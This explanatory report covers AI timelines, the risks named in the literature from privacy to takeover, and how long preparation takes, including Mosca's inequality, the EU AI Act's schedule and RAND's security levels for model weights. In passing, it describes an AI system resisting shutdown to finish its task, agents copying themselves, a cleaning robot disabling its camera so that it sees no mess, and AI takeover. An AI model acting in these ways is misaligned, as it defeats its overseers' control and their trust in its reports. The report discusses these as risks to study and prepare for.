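# Why Knowing Whether Rapid AI Progress Is Near Matters for Privacy and Safety Preparation

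## What is meant by rapid AI progress being near

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as matching human experts at most intellectual work. Governments, companies and researchers want these estimates for planning, because laws take years to pass and engineers take years to replace insecure software or learn how to test a new kind of machine. Much of that work can wait for better information if powerful AI is decades away, but some of it is already late if powerful AI is only a few years away. For this reason, people have argued since before the current generation of AI systems that those who will have to deal with AI's effects, including its effects on privacy and safety, need some warning of whether fast progress is coming.

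### An early attempt to measure progress

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American non-profit that campaigns and litigates for privacy and civil liberties online. In June 2017 Peter Eckersley, its chief computer scientist, and his colleague Yomna Nasser launched a project to measure the progress of AI research. In its announcement, EFF asked what the ratio of hype to real progress was, and which problems machine learning (software that learns a task from examples) had solved well, which it was close to solving, and which remained exceptionally hard. EFF asked because it wanted to know which types of AI called for legal, political and technical safety work. It warned that badly designed or badly used machine learning can violate privacy, threaten safety and perpetuate inequality, and said people should be able to anticipate those risks.

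*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) was a public notebook, a web page of text, code and charts that anyone could correct or extend. It divided AI research into "problems", which were important categories of task, such as recognising what is in a picture. A problem often had several "metrics", usually standard test datasets, though some problems had none yet. Each metric had "measurements", the scores that particular programs had reached on particular dates. Plotting these scores over time gave a rough curve of progress. According to Data Skeptic's 2018 summary, *Progress in AI*, the notebook had 11 areas, of which games, vision, written language and spoken language were the most developed.

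The entries record what AI could do at the time. Programs that learn by trial and reward played most Atari games better than people did. A system from the Allen Institute for AI scored about 61% on elementary-school science questions without diagrams. Writing a computer program from a description in ordinary English was still "a very unsolved problem".

Eckersley and Nasser covered safety and privacy in much less depth. They listed several safety problems for general AI agents, such as how to stop an autonomous agent from copying itself without limit, but had no metric for plotting progress on any of them. They expected many of the interesting privacy problems to come more from how people choose to apply the technology than from algorithmic progress. This limits the usefulness of charts of test scores, which can show that systems are becoming more capable but not how people will use them.

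Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raises a related doubt in Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?*. He argues that decision-makers need a broad grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than granular measures of progress. That seems right for deciding what a privacy law should protect. It is less convincing on when the work should start, since a legislature cannot determine from values alone whether it has two years or twenty to prepare.

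In *AI metrics*, the project's guide for contributors, Eckersley and Nasser write that they do not know when human-level AI will arrive and that the project is not meant to answer that question. EFF still drew a policy conclusion from the notebook's data. In September 2017, Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017) submitted *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* to a committee of the British House of Lords that was taking evidence on AI. They told the committee that the pace of progress over the next 5, 10 and 20 years was highly uncertain, but that the field was advancing rapidly on a very wide range of problems and that there was some possibility of "drastically transformative" AI within 10 to 30 years.

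EFF thought most questions about that longer term were better suited to academic research and science fiction than to concrete policy, but it made an exception for computer security. Insecure computers would almost certainly become much more dangerous if such AI arrived, so even the possibility was a reason to fund secure computing immediately. Security work is also slow. *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) estimates that an AI firm would need about ten years to protect its programs from expert thieves.

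EFF stopped updating the notebook after 2017 and keeps the page for historical interest. Keeping such a count is laborious, and EFF was not alone in finding AI hard to follow. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), a parallel effort, came with the admission that even experts struggle to track progress across the field.

### The milestones

A forecast needs a clear target, because vague ones have a poor record. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) contrasts most past attempts with one success. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world's best player in 1997. General intelligence has no accepted rating scale like the one for chess, and people who argue about timelines are often arguing about different events. The blogger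 thezvi raises this problem in *Quickly, There's No Time* by asking, "Time Until What?"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar target and the most loosely defined. Roughly, it means AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds. Eckersley and Nasser tagged tasks "agi" if most capable humans can do them, and "super" if only the very best humans, or whole organisations, can. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, uses the term AGI only casually and forecasts narrower milestones. One milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To meet the test for this milestone, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Superintelligence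 is a more advanced stage, at which AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Small differences in the wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. The same group cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that outperform humans at every task should also be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap probably has more to do with how people interpret the questions than with the technology.

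Transformative AI is defined by its effects. It is AI able to change civilisation on a large scale, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report defined it as AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's. An AI could meet this definition by upending the economy while remaining worse than people at some things. The threshold is vague enough that two people could disagree for years about whether the world had crossed it, but it is still useful for planning because it marks roughly the time by which most preparations need to be working.

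The superhuman AI researcher is a much more specific milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Such a system might be useless for other jobs, such as nursing or plumbing. Forecasters care about it because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research.

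How far that feedback goes depends on two opposing tendencies. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, while AI systems get better at choosing research directions and experiments, a skill AI Futures Project calls research taste. If taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty, each doubling of the research speed-up from AI takes less time than the last. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and further gains require more computing power.

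### Date, pace and spread

Someone who asks whether rapid AI progress is near may be asking one of three questions, which can have different answers. The first is when a given milestone will arrive. The second is how fast capabilities will grow per calendar year around that date. The third, which a hospital manager or a data-protection official may have in mind, is how long it will be before the new systems change anything in their own work.

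Two forecasters might agree on the exact day a superhuman AI researcher will appear, and that the next doubling of research speed will take six months (a figure invented for illustration), but disagree about later doublings. One might expect each to take 70% as long as the one before, roughly the ratio in the model behind AI 2027. The other might expect each to take 20% longer than the one before, the median case in the same group's December 2025 model if only research taste improves. Growth in computing power would speed up the slower case.

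| Doublings since the milestone | Months elapsed if each is 30% shorter | Months elapsed if each is 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 15 | 32 |
| 5 | 17 | 45 |

Five doublings make a 32-fold increase. Suppose a security repair takes two years and the people responsible for it start on the day of the milestone. On the slower path, they finish soon after the third doubling, having had time to learn from the early systems, but on the faster path they finish seven months after the fifth. Anyone who believes the faster forecast therefore has to start before the milestone, even though its date is the same in both forecasts.

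The AI Futures Project's simulations cover an even wider range, from a climb to superintelligence within months of the superhuman researcher to an acceleration that gradually fades. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) calls this later stretch "at least as important to forecast" as the dates and says it gets far less attention. People may also fail to notice the milestone on the day it happens. In the 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Gillula expected progress to come through a gradual series of software releases, with significant moments that are hard to detect.

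How soon society feels an advance depends heavily on what is already in place. For surveillance, the delay can be short. Eckersley and colleagues pointed out that the labour of sifting through data used to limit mass surveillance; to watch everyone, East Germany recruited one informant for every 6.5 citizens. The equipment for collecting data was already deployed by 2017, so software that can sift it takes effect without much new construction.

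A single laboratory advance can cause harm before it brings benefits, because protection usually spreads more slowly than attacks. Eckersley and Nasser treated finding security flaws automatically as a separate problem from getting defensive tools onto every system that matters, including ordinary smartphones and systems that perform important functions. An attacker can exploit the first flaw an AI system finds, while the defender has to wait for the owners of affected machines to install the repair, and some never will.

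### How to read a forecast

Nobody can determine from current evidence when any of these milestones will arrive, so careful forecasters assign probabilities across many years. The probability curve usually rises quickly to a peak and then declines slowly over decades, because a milestone not yet reached cannot arrive before today, but shortages of chips, energy, data or ideas could delay it for a very long time.

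An invented example shows how this affects the summary figures. A forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in the first year from now, 16% in the second, 12% in the third, 9% in the fourth and 7% in the fifth, and spreads the remaining 46% thinly over later decades. The most likely year, or mode, is the second, but the milestone has only a 26% chance of arriving by the end of that year. The median, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%, falls in the fifth year. If the cumulative chance reaches 90% after thirty years, the 80% interval runs from the end of year one to year thirty, with a 10% chance on each side. "Year two", "year five" and "some time in the next thirty years" all accurately describe this one forecast. A planner who aims to be ready by the median date has an even chance of being late.

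In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The group has since revised its estimates, but a range this wide is typical of published forecasts.

Readers who confuse different kinds of forecast figures can overestimate how much a forecaster's view has changed, or see a change where there was none. The year in the title of AI 2027 was a most likely year. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared it with the output of AI Futures Project's new model and reported that the experts had postponed their prediction. AI Futures Project explained that the new figure was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date can differ noticeably from the median of many simulations with varied inputs, and neither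 is the most likely date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, did move to a later median for AGI, from 2028 to December 2030.

Surveys have a similar weakness. Respondents' forecasts differ noticeably depending on whether researchers ask how likely a milestone is by a certain year or ask for the year by which it reaches a certain probability.

Many forecasts also depend on a condition that headlines tend to omit. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. An engineer with no say in the matter may reasonably plan on that assumption, but a government with the power to impose a slowdown has to read the forecast as an estimate of what happens if it decides not to.

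## The challenges named in the literature, from privacy to safety

Researchers have published dozens of lists of what could go wrong with AI. The early lists treated privacy separately from the control of very capable systems, and writers on AI still disagree about whether to separate them. The lists matter for planning because the challenges depend on time in different ways.

### How the lists have grown

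*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the agenda behind an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It lists privacy as a short-term priority, along with unemployment, autonomous weapons and liability for driverless cars. It asks how AI's ability to interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails should interact with the right to privacy. Its long-term priorities concern systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Such a system might, for example, resist being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing its task. Russell and colleagues compare research on such risks to home insurance, which people buy even though a fire is unlikely.

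The two halves of the agenda overlap more than the layout suggests. Both include security, human control, and methods for proving that a system meets its specification and for checking that the specification is the right one.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on the narrower subject of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed machine-learning systems. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or disable its camera so that it sees no mess. It cannot keep asking people which objects to throw away. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated accidents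 as a separate class of problem. The paper became a standard reference, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what the technical framework does not adequately address.

There are now enough lists for researchers to study the lists themselves. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe a database they run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They found 43 documents in their original search and have added 31 on experts' recommendations. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, sorted into seven domains:

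- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- the failures and limitations of AI systems themselves

The domains divide into 24 subdomains. Compromise of privacy appears in 56% of the documents, and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals appears in 49%. The privacy figure is probably too low, because Slattery and colleagues put mass surveillance under malicious use, in a subdomain that appears in 51% of the documents. They also warn that writers use "privacy" for very different risks, such as a model leaking personal details from its training data and a government watching its citizens. Concentration of power appears in 41% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems in only 3% (two documents).

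These percentages measure how often the documents mention each risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a rarely mentioned risk may be either minor or neglected. A planner who relies on a single list will typically miss two-thirds of the 24 subdomains, because the average document covers eight.

Not every list has grown. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They cover eight risks in three groups:

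- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that harm from the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual imagery was well documented, and that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations. It found no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers was falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. It judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

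The 2025 edition also covered privacy, bias, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they present their work as a complement to broader assessments such as that of a United Nations scientific panel. A government that took its list of risks only from the 2026 edition would therefore omit privacy.

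### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which the scientific, technical and political developments of 1925 to 2025 happen within the ten years after 1925. In this version, the first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

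The danger MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is that technology would speed up while people and institutions would not. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. They compare this mismatch to living through the past century with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

They think a speed-up of this size is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of the world's research, but once AI does about as much research as humans, total effort begins to grow at close to AI's rate.

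Extra effort does not turn into progress one for one. MacAskill and Moorhouse model the growth rate of technology as proportional to

(C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here C is cognitive labour, P is physical labour and equipment, and A is the current level of technology. If P stays fixed, making technology grow ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much cognitive labour. The last term reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If A doubles and the inputs stay the same, the growth rate falls to about a fifth. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude, on cautious assumptions, that a century of progress in a decade would need a 10,000-fold increase in cognitive research effort. They project that AI research capability would grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, if nobody agrees to slow down.

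The margin is huge, but it depends on how the formula combines thinking with physical work. In this model, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. But more thinking will not shorten experiments that take a fixed time, such as a five-year clinical trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this and expect progress to speed up much more in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics.

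They call the most important resulting problems "grand challenges". A development qualifies if how we handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between immediate human extinction and the best possible civilisation. This includes more than threats to survival. For example, a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently hold 1% of all resources could qualify.

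The first challenge on the list is AI takeover, which could happen if AI systems became able to outsmart people while having goals that conflict with human interests. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, aims to prevent this. The next challenge is highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones.

Concentration of power is a danger even if AI systems obey orders perfectly. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate, and an automated army would remove that check. Value lock-in occurs when a regime or ideology makes itself very hard to change, for example by staffing the state with exact copies of a loyal AI system. AI could also threaten privacy by searching huge amounts of surveillance data for dissenters, although MacAskill and Moorhouse add that better surveillance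 could help catch bioterrorists.

Some of the other challenges sound more remote. AI systems may come to have experiences that matter morally, and lawmakers would then have to decide what rights to give digital minds that can copy themselves and, perhaps, their votes. In space, the first country or company to take resources could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. New competitive pressures could reward whoever takes the most risks with safety. AI could also cause epistemic disruption, damaging people's ability to work out what is true by persuading them of falsehoods or making them too suspicious to accept good evidence. The list ends with the challenge of sharing new abundance and with "unknown unknowns".

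At the usual pace of progress, much of this would be work for later generations. Suppose a dispute over mining asteroids would normally become urgent in 2090. If progress became ten times faster in 2030, the dispute would become urgent in 2036, and a parliament elected every five years would have one or two elections in which to prepare, instead of twelve.

### How the challenges depend on time

Loss of privacy, fraud and discrimination are harms that AI already causes, and they grow as people use it more. The arrival date of superhuman AI has little bearing on whether to start work on them, though it does affect how large they may become.

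Other harms begin when AI reaches a particular capability. AI adds little to the danger of a novice making a biological weapon until a system can guide them through it, and may then add a great deal on the day that system is released. The expected date of reaching the capability matters most for these harms. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

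Other challenges are dangerous mainly if AI progress is fast. Given several decades, governments could probably agree on rules for space resources or the legal status of digital minds, but rapid progress could create these problems before institutions have an answer.

Cyberattacks fit more than one description because they already cause damage and could become much worse if AI could find flaws faster than people can repair them. The table below gives the main timing for each challenge. Reversibility, in the last column, is a judgement based on how each harm works, because nobody has measured it across the whole list.

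| Challenge | Present now or later | What makes it worse | Can the damage be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Now | More stored data and cheaper analysis | Rarely, because nobody can recall every copy |
| Discrimination by automated decisions | Now | Wider use in lending, hiring and policing | Partly, through appeals and compensation |
| Fraud and fake sexual imagery | Now | Cheaper and more convincing fakes | Money sometimes, humiliation seldom |
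| Cyberattacks | Now | Flaws found faster than owners repair them | Systems usually, stolen data no |
| Job losses | Early signs in some occupations | Automation that outpaces retraining | Largely, with time and money |
| Dependence on AI and weaker judgement | Early signs | Heavier reliance on AI advice and companionship | Probably, for most individuals |
| Epistemic disruption | Partly now | More persuasive systems and general distrust | Slowly |
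| Biological and other highly destructive weapons | Near or after a capability threshold | Cheaper expertise and materials | No |
| AI takeover | Later, after a capability threshold | Capable, autonomous systems with the wrong goals | Probably not |
| Concentration of power | Later in its extreme form | Automated armies and very unequal growth | Rarely, once a group controls the means of force |
| Value lock-in | Later | Loyal AI staff and mass surveillance | Hardly ever |
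| Mistreatment of digital minds | Unknown | Mass production before anyone can test for sentience | Laws yes, suffering no |
| Seizure of space resources | Later | Cheap launches without agreed rules | With great difficulty |
| Races that reward recklessness | Now in a milder form | A bigger prize for being first | The race perhaps, its accidents often not |
| Failure to share new wealth | Later | Ownership in few hands | Yes, if governments can still redistribute |

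Most of the irreversible damage in the table lies in the future. Privacy is the main exception, because people are losing it now and can rarely get it back.

It is hard to choose when to act on any of these challenges because people struggle to predict a technology's effects while it is young, and by the time the effects are clear, it is often too late to change them. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when effects are close enough to current trends to foresee but not yet entrenched. That advice depends on technology advancing at an ordinary pace. If it advanced ten times faster, the same amount of change would take only 6 to 18 months, which is too little time to pass most laws.

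### The dispute over present and distant harms

Many critics think extreme future risks already get too much attention. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, "purely hypothetical". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that talk of speculative future systems distracts from demonstrated harms and serves technology companies' interests. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

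Part of the objection is about whose harms count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether existential risk is the most important danger, a view it associates with wealthy groups in the global North. Its examples of present damage include misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate chatbots. It also cites a British House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, although the Lords did not rule out catastrophe.

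Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think that the two camps have partly misunderstood each other. They argue that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI or much more advanced systems
- whether to study immediate effects or distant ones
- how much certainty to require
- how far to favour the most extreme outcomes

Any combination of these is possible. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of privacy, where data-intensive applications of existing AI may change for generations what people regard as private. A researcher who divides the field into near-term and long-term camps may overlook this long-term effect of a near-term technology.

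They also show how the labels can distract from the real disagreement in a debate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was close. The disagreement was actually about how important and practical it was to work on the problem already.

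Other writers look for causal links between the two kinds of harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing and near-future AI could increase other threats to humanity's survival, even without superintelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp boundary in the field between catastrophic and lesser harms. Such links are a good reason for the two groups of researchers to cooperate, but they do not show how to divide a fixed budget.

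Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim that distant risks draw attention away from present ones. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

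Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

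People who read about existential risks became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If the distraction argument were right, they would also have become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
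| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (scale of 1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that resembles distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. There, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

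This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and it is little help in judging institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, while a ministry that hires ten specialists in biological weapons may have no money left for privacy inspectors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

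Evidence from the wider public debate gives the critics little support so far. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the argument that existential risk distracts from immediate harms. It finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or even grown alongside discussion of existential risk. Both can grow while the subject attracts new attention and money, but this may not continue if budgets stop growing.

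People who worry mainly about catastrophe also have a practical reason to take present harms seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. A campaign for stronger AI laws may therefore win more support by starting with harms voters already recognise, even if its organisers care most about later ones.

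## When preparation has to begin

A government or company needs to know the latest date on which it can start preparing, whichever harms it prioritizes. Cryptographers work out this date with a simple rule that applies to almost anything that takes years to prepare.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised the rule for the threat from quantum computers, which exploit quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. A large one could break the public-key encryption in use across the internet. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations need to replace this encryption before such a machine exists, and earlier still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. Under the rule, they should worry if

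X + Y > Z

Here X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years it takes to change the systems, and Z is how many years until someone can break the old encryption.

In an invented example, a hospital's patient records must stay secret for 10 years (X), replacing its encryption takes 8 years (Y), and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years (Z). If the hospital starts now, it will send records under the old encryption until year 8, and the last of them must stay secret until year 18. Anyone who copied that record off the network and kept it could read it in year 15, three years too soon. Other records sent after year 5 would be exposed for shorter periods, because they too must stay secret past year 15. To protect every record, the hospital would have to finish by year 5, so it should have started three years ago.

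The latest safe starting date is therefore Z − X − Y years from now. If this number is negative, some data will be exposed whatever happens. The work is still worth doing, because each year the hospital cuts from the eight protects another year of records.

If Y alone is greater than Z, the old encryption fails while people still depend on it. Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security* contrasts this with ordinary security failures. A company can patch a software bug or dismiss a corrupt employee soon after discovering the problem, but replacing a system's cryptography generally takes years.

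The same reasoning applies to any preparation that takes time to put in place. Y becomes the lead time, from starting the preparation to having it work. Z is the time until the danger arrives, and X is how long before the danger the measure must already be working. For a ban on a dangerous product, X is zero. For a team of inspectors who need two years of practice on weaker AI systems before they can judge a dangerous one, X is two years.

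### When the date is a probability

Nobody knows Z, either for quantum computers or for advanced AI. The simplest way to allow for this is to suppose that the threat has the same chance, h, of arriving in each year if it has not arrived already. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through L years in a row is (1 − h)^L. A preparation with a lead time of L years is therefore late with probability

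1 − (1 − h)^L

All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Late if L = 1 | Late if L = 3 | Late if L = 5 | Late if L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |

The last column also describes a five-year project that starts three years late. If the yearly chance is 5%, the delay raises the chance of missing the deadline from 23% to 34%. If it is 20%, the increase is from 67% to 83%. The delay adds the most, about 17 percentage points, when the yearly chance is around 15%. At 50% it adds only 3 points, because the project would almost certainly have been late anyway. A planner who believes the yearly chance is 50% should look for a quicker measure, since one that takes a year still has an even chance of being finished in time.

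If the measure has to be working X years before the threat arrives, the exponent becomes L + X, which is 18 for the hospital. Even if the threat has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the hospital has a 60% chance of exposing some of its records.

The model assumes the same chance every year, but a forecaster may think the next few years fairly safe and the following ones much less so. Suppose the chance is 5% a year for five years and 20% a year after that. The five-year project still has a 23% chance of being late if it starts now, but a three-year delay raises this to 60%. The model also treats L as known, although large projects often overrun, and it counts being a week late the same as being a decade late. It leaves out the downsides of preparing too early. Finally, it assumes that preparing has no effect on the threat, which would be wrong for a treaty that slows AI development.

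### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious case to measure because it is a broad AI law with a long public record. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an entry in its legislative register, dates the proposal to 21 April 2021. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation, covers the negotiations up to December 2023. The later dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

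| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and national governments reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 7 months |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| The first bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Most other rules apply and enforcement starts | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
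| Rules for high-risk uses, such as in education and migration, apply | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and toys, apply | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates reflect postponements of 16 months and a year. Lawmakers explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. A law's lead time therefore includes a lot of work after the vote.

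The postponement went quickly. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, it was proposed in November 2025, and the German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet. Lawmakers adopted the change on 8 July 2026, and it took effect less than a week before that deadline.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the reform was mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a later date fixes neither problem. Supporters of strict rules can conclude from the delay that extra time counts as preparation only if someone uses it to finish the standards.

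Technology changes faster than legislators can write and revise the rules for it, a difficulty lawyers call the pacing problem. A law can fall behind both before it is finished and after it is in force. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, and six days before the national governments agreed their negotiating position. In July 2026 the EU had to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems had come into wide use since the Act was adopted. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force, which was too late for people whose images were already circulating.

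Faster technology would widen the gap, because many official procedures follow fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The American medicines regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times faster, the AI Act's timetable would span as much change as about 73 years at the old rate.

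The pacing problem is worst for rules that name particular technologies and less severe for broad laws. The EU's data-protection law already covers personal data that companies process with AI, whatever the model, so a regulator can act on a new privacy harm without waiting for a new statute. Some of the slowness is also arguably useful, since 15 days' notice gives outsiders time to prepare objections.

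### Secure buildings and trained people

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. In a study of how to prevent such theft, the American research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported RAND's view that the necessary measures could take five years, or until 2029, to put in place.

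Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security specialists from across the AI industry. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were between the second and third levels. The group wanted them to have the option of SL5 by mid-2028, but Thiergart thought the effort was already "probably about three years late". The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), gives the target as 2028 or 2029.

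The draft standard focuses mainly on the security measures that take longest to put in place. It is meant to stop attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This requires windowless rooms that block radio signals, carefully vetted staff, a network with no outside connection, and AI chips that can keep weights encrypted even if the computer around them has been compromised. Chip makers need years to develop such features, and a customer who asks for them after the design is settled has to wait for a later chip.

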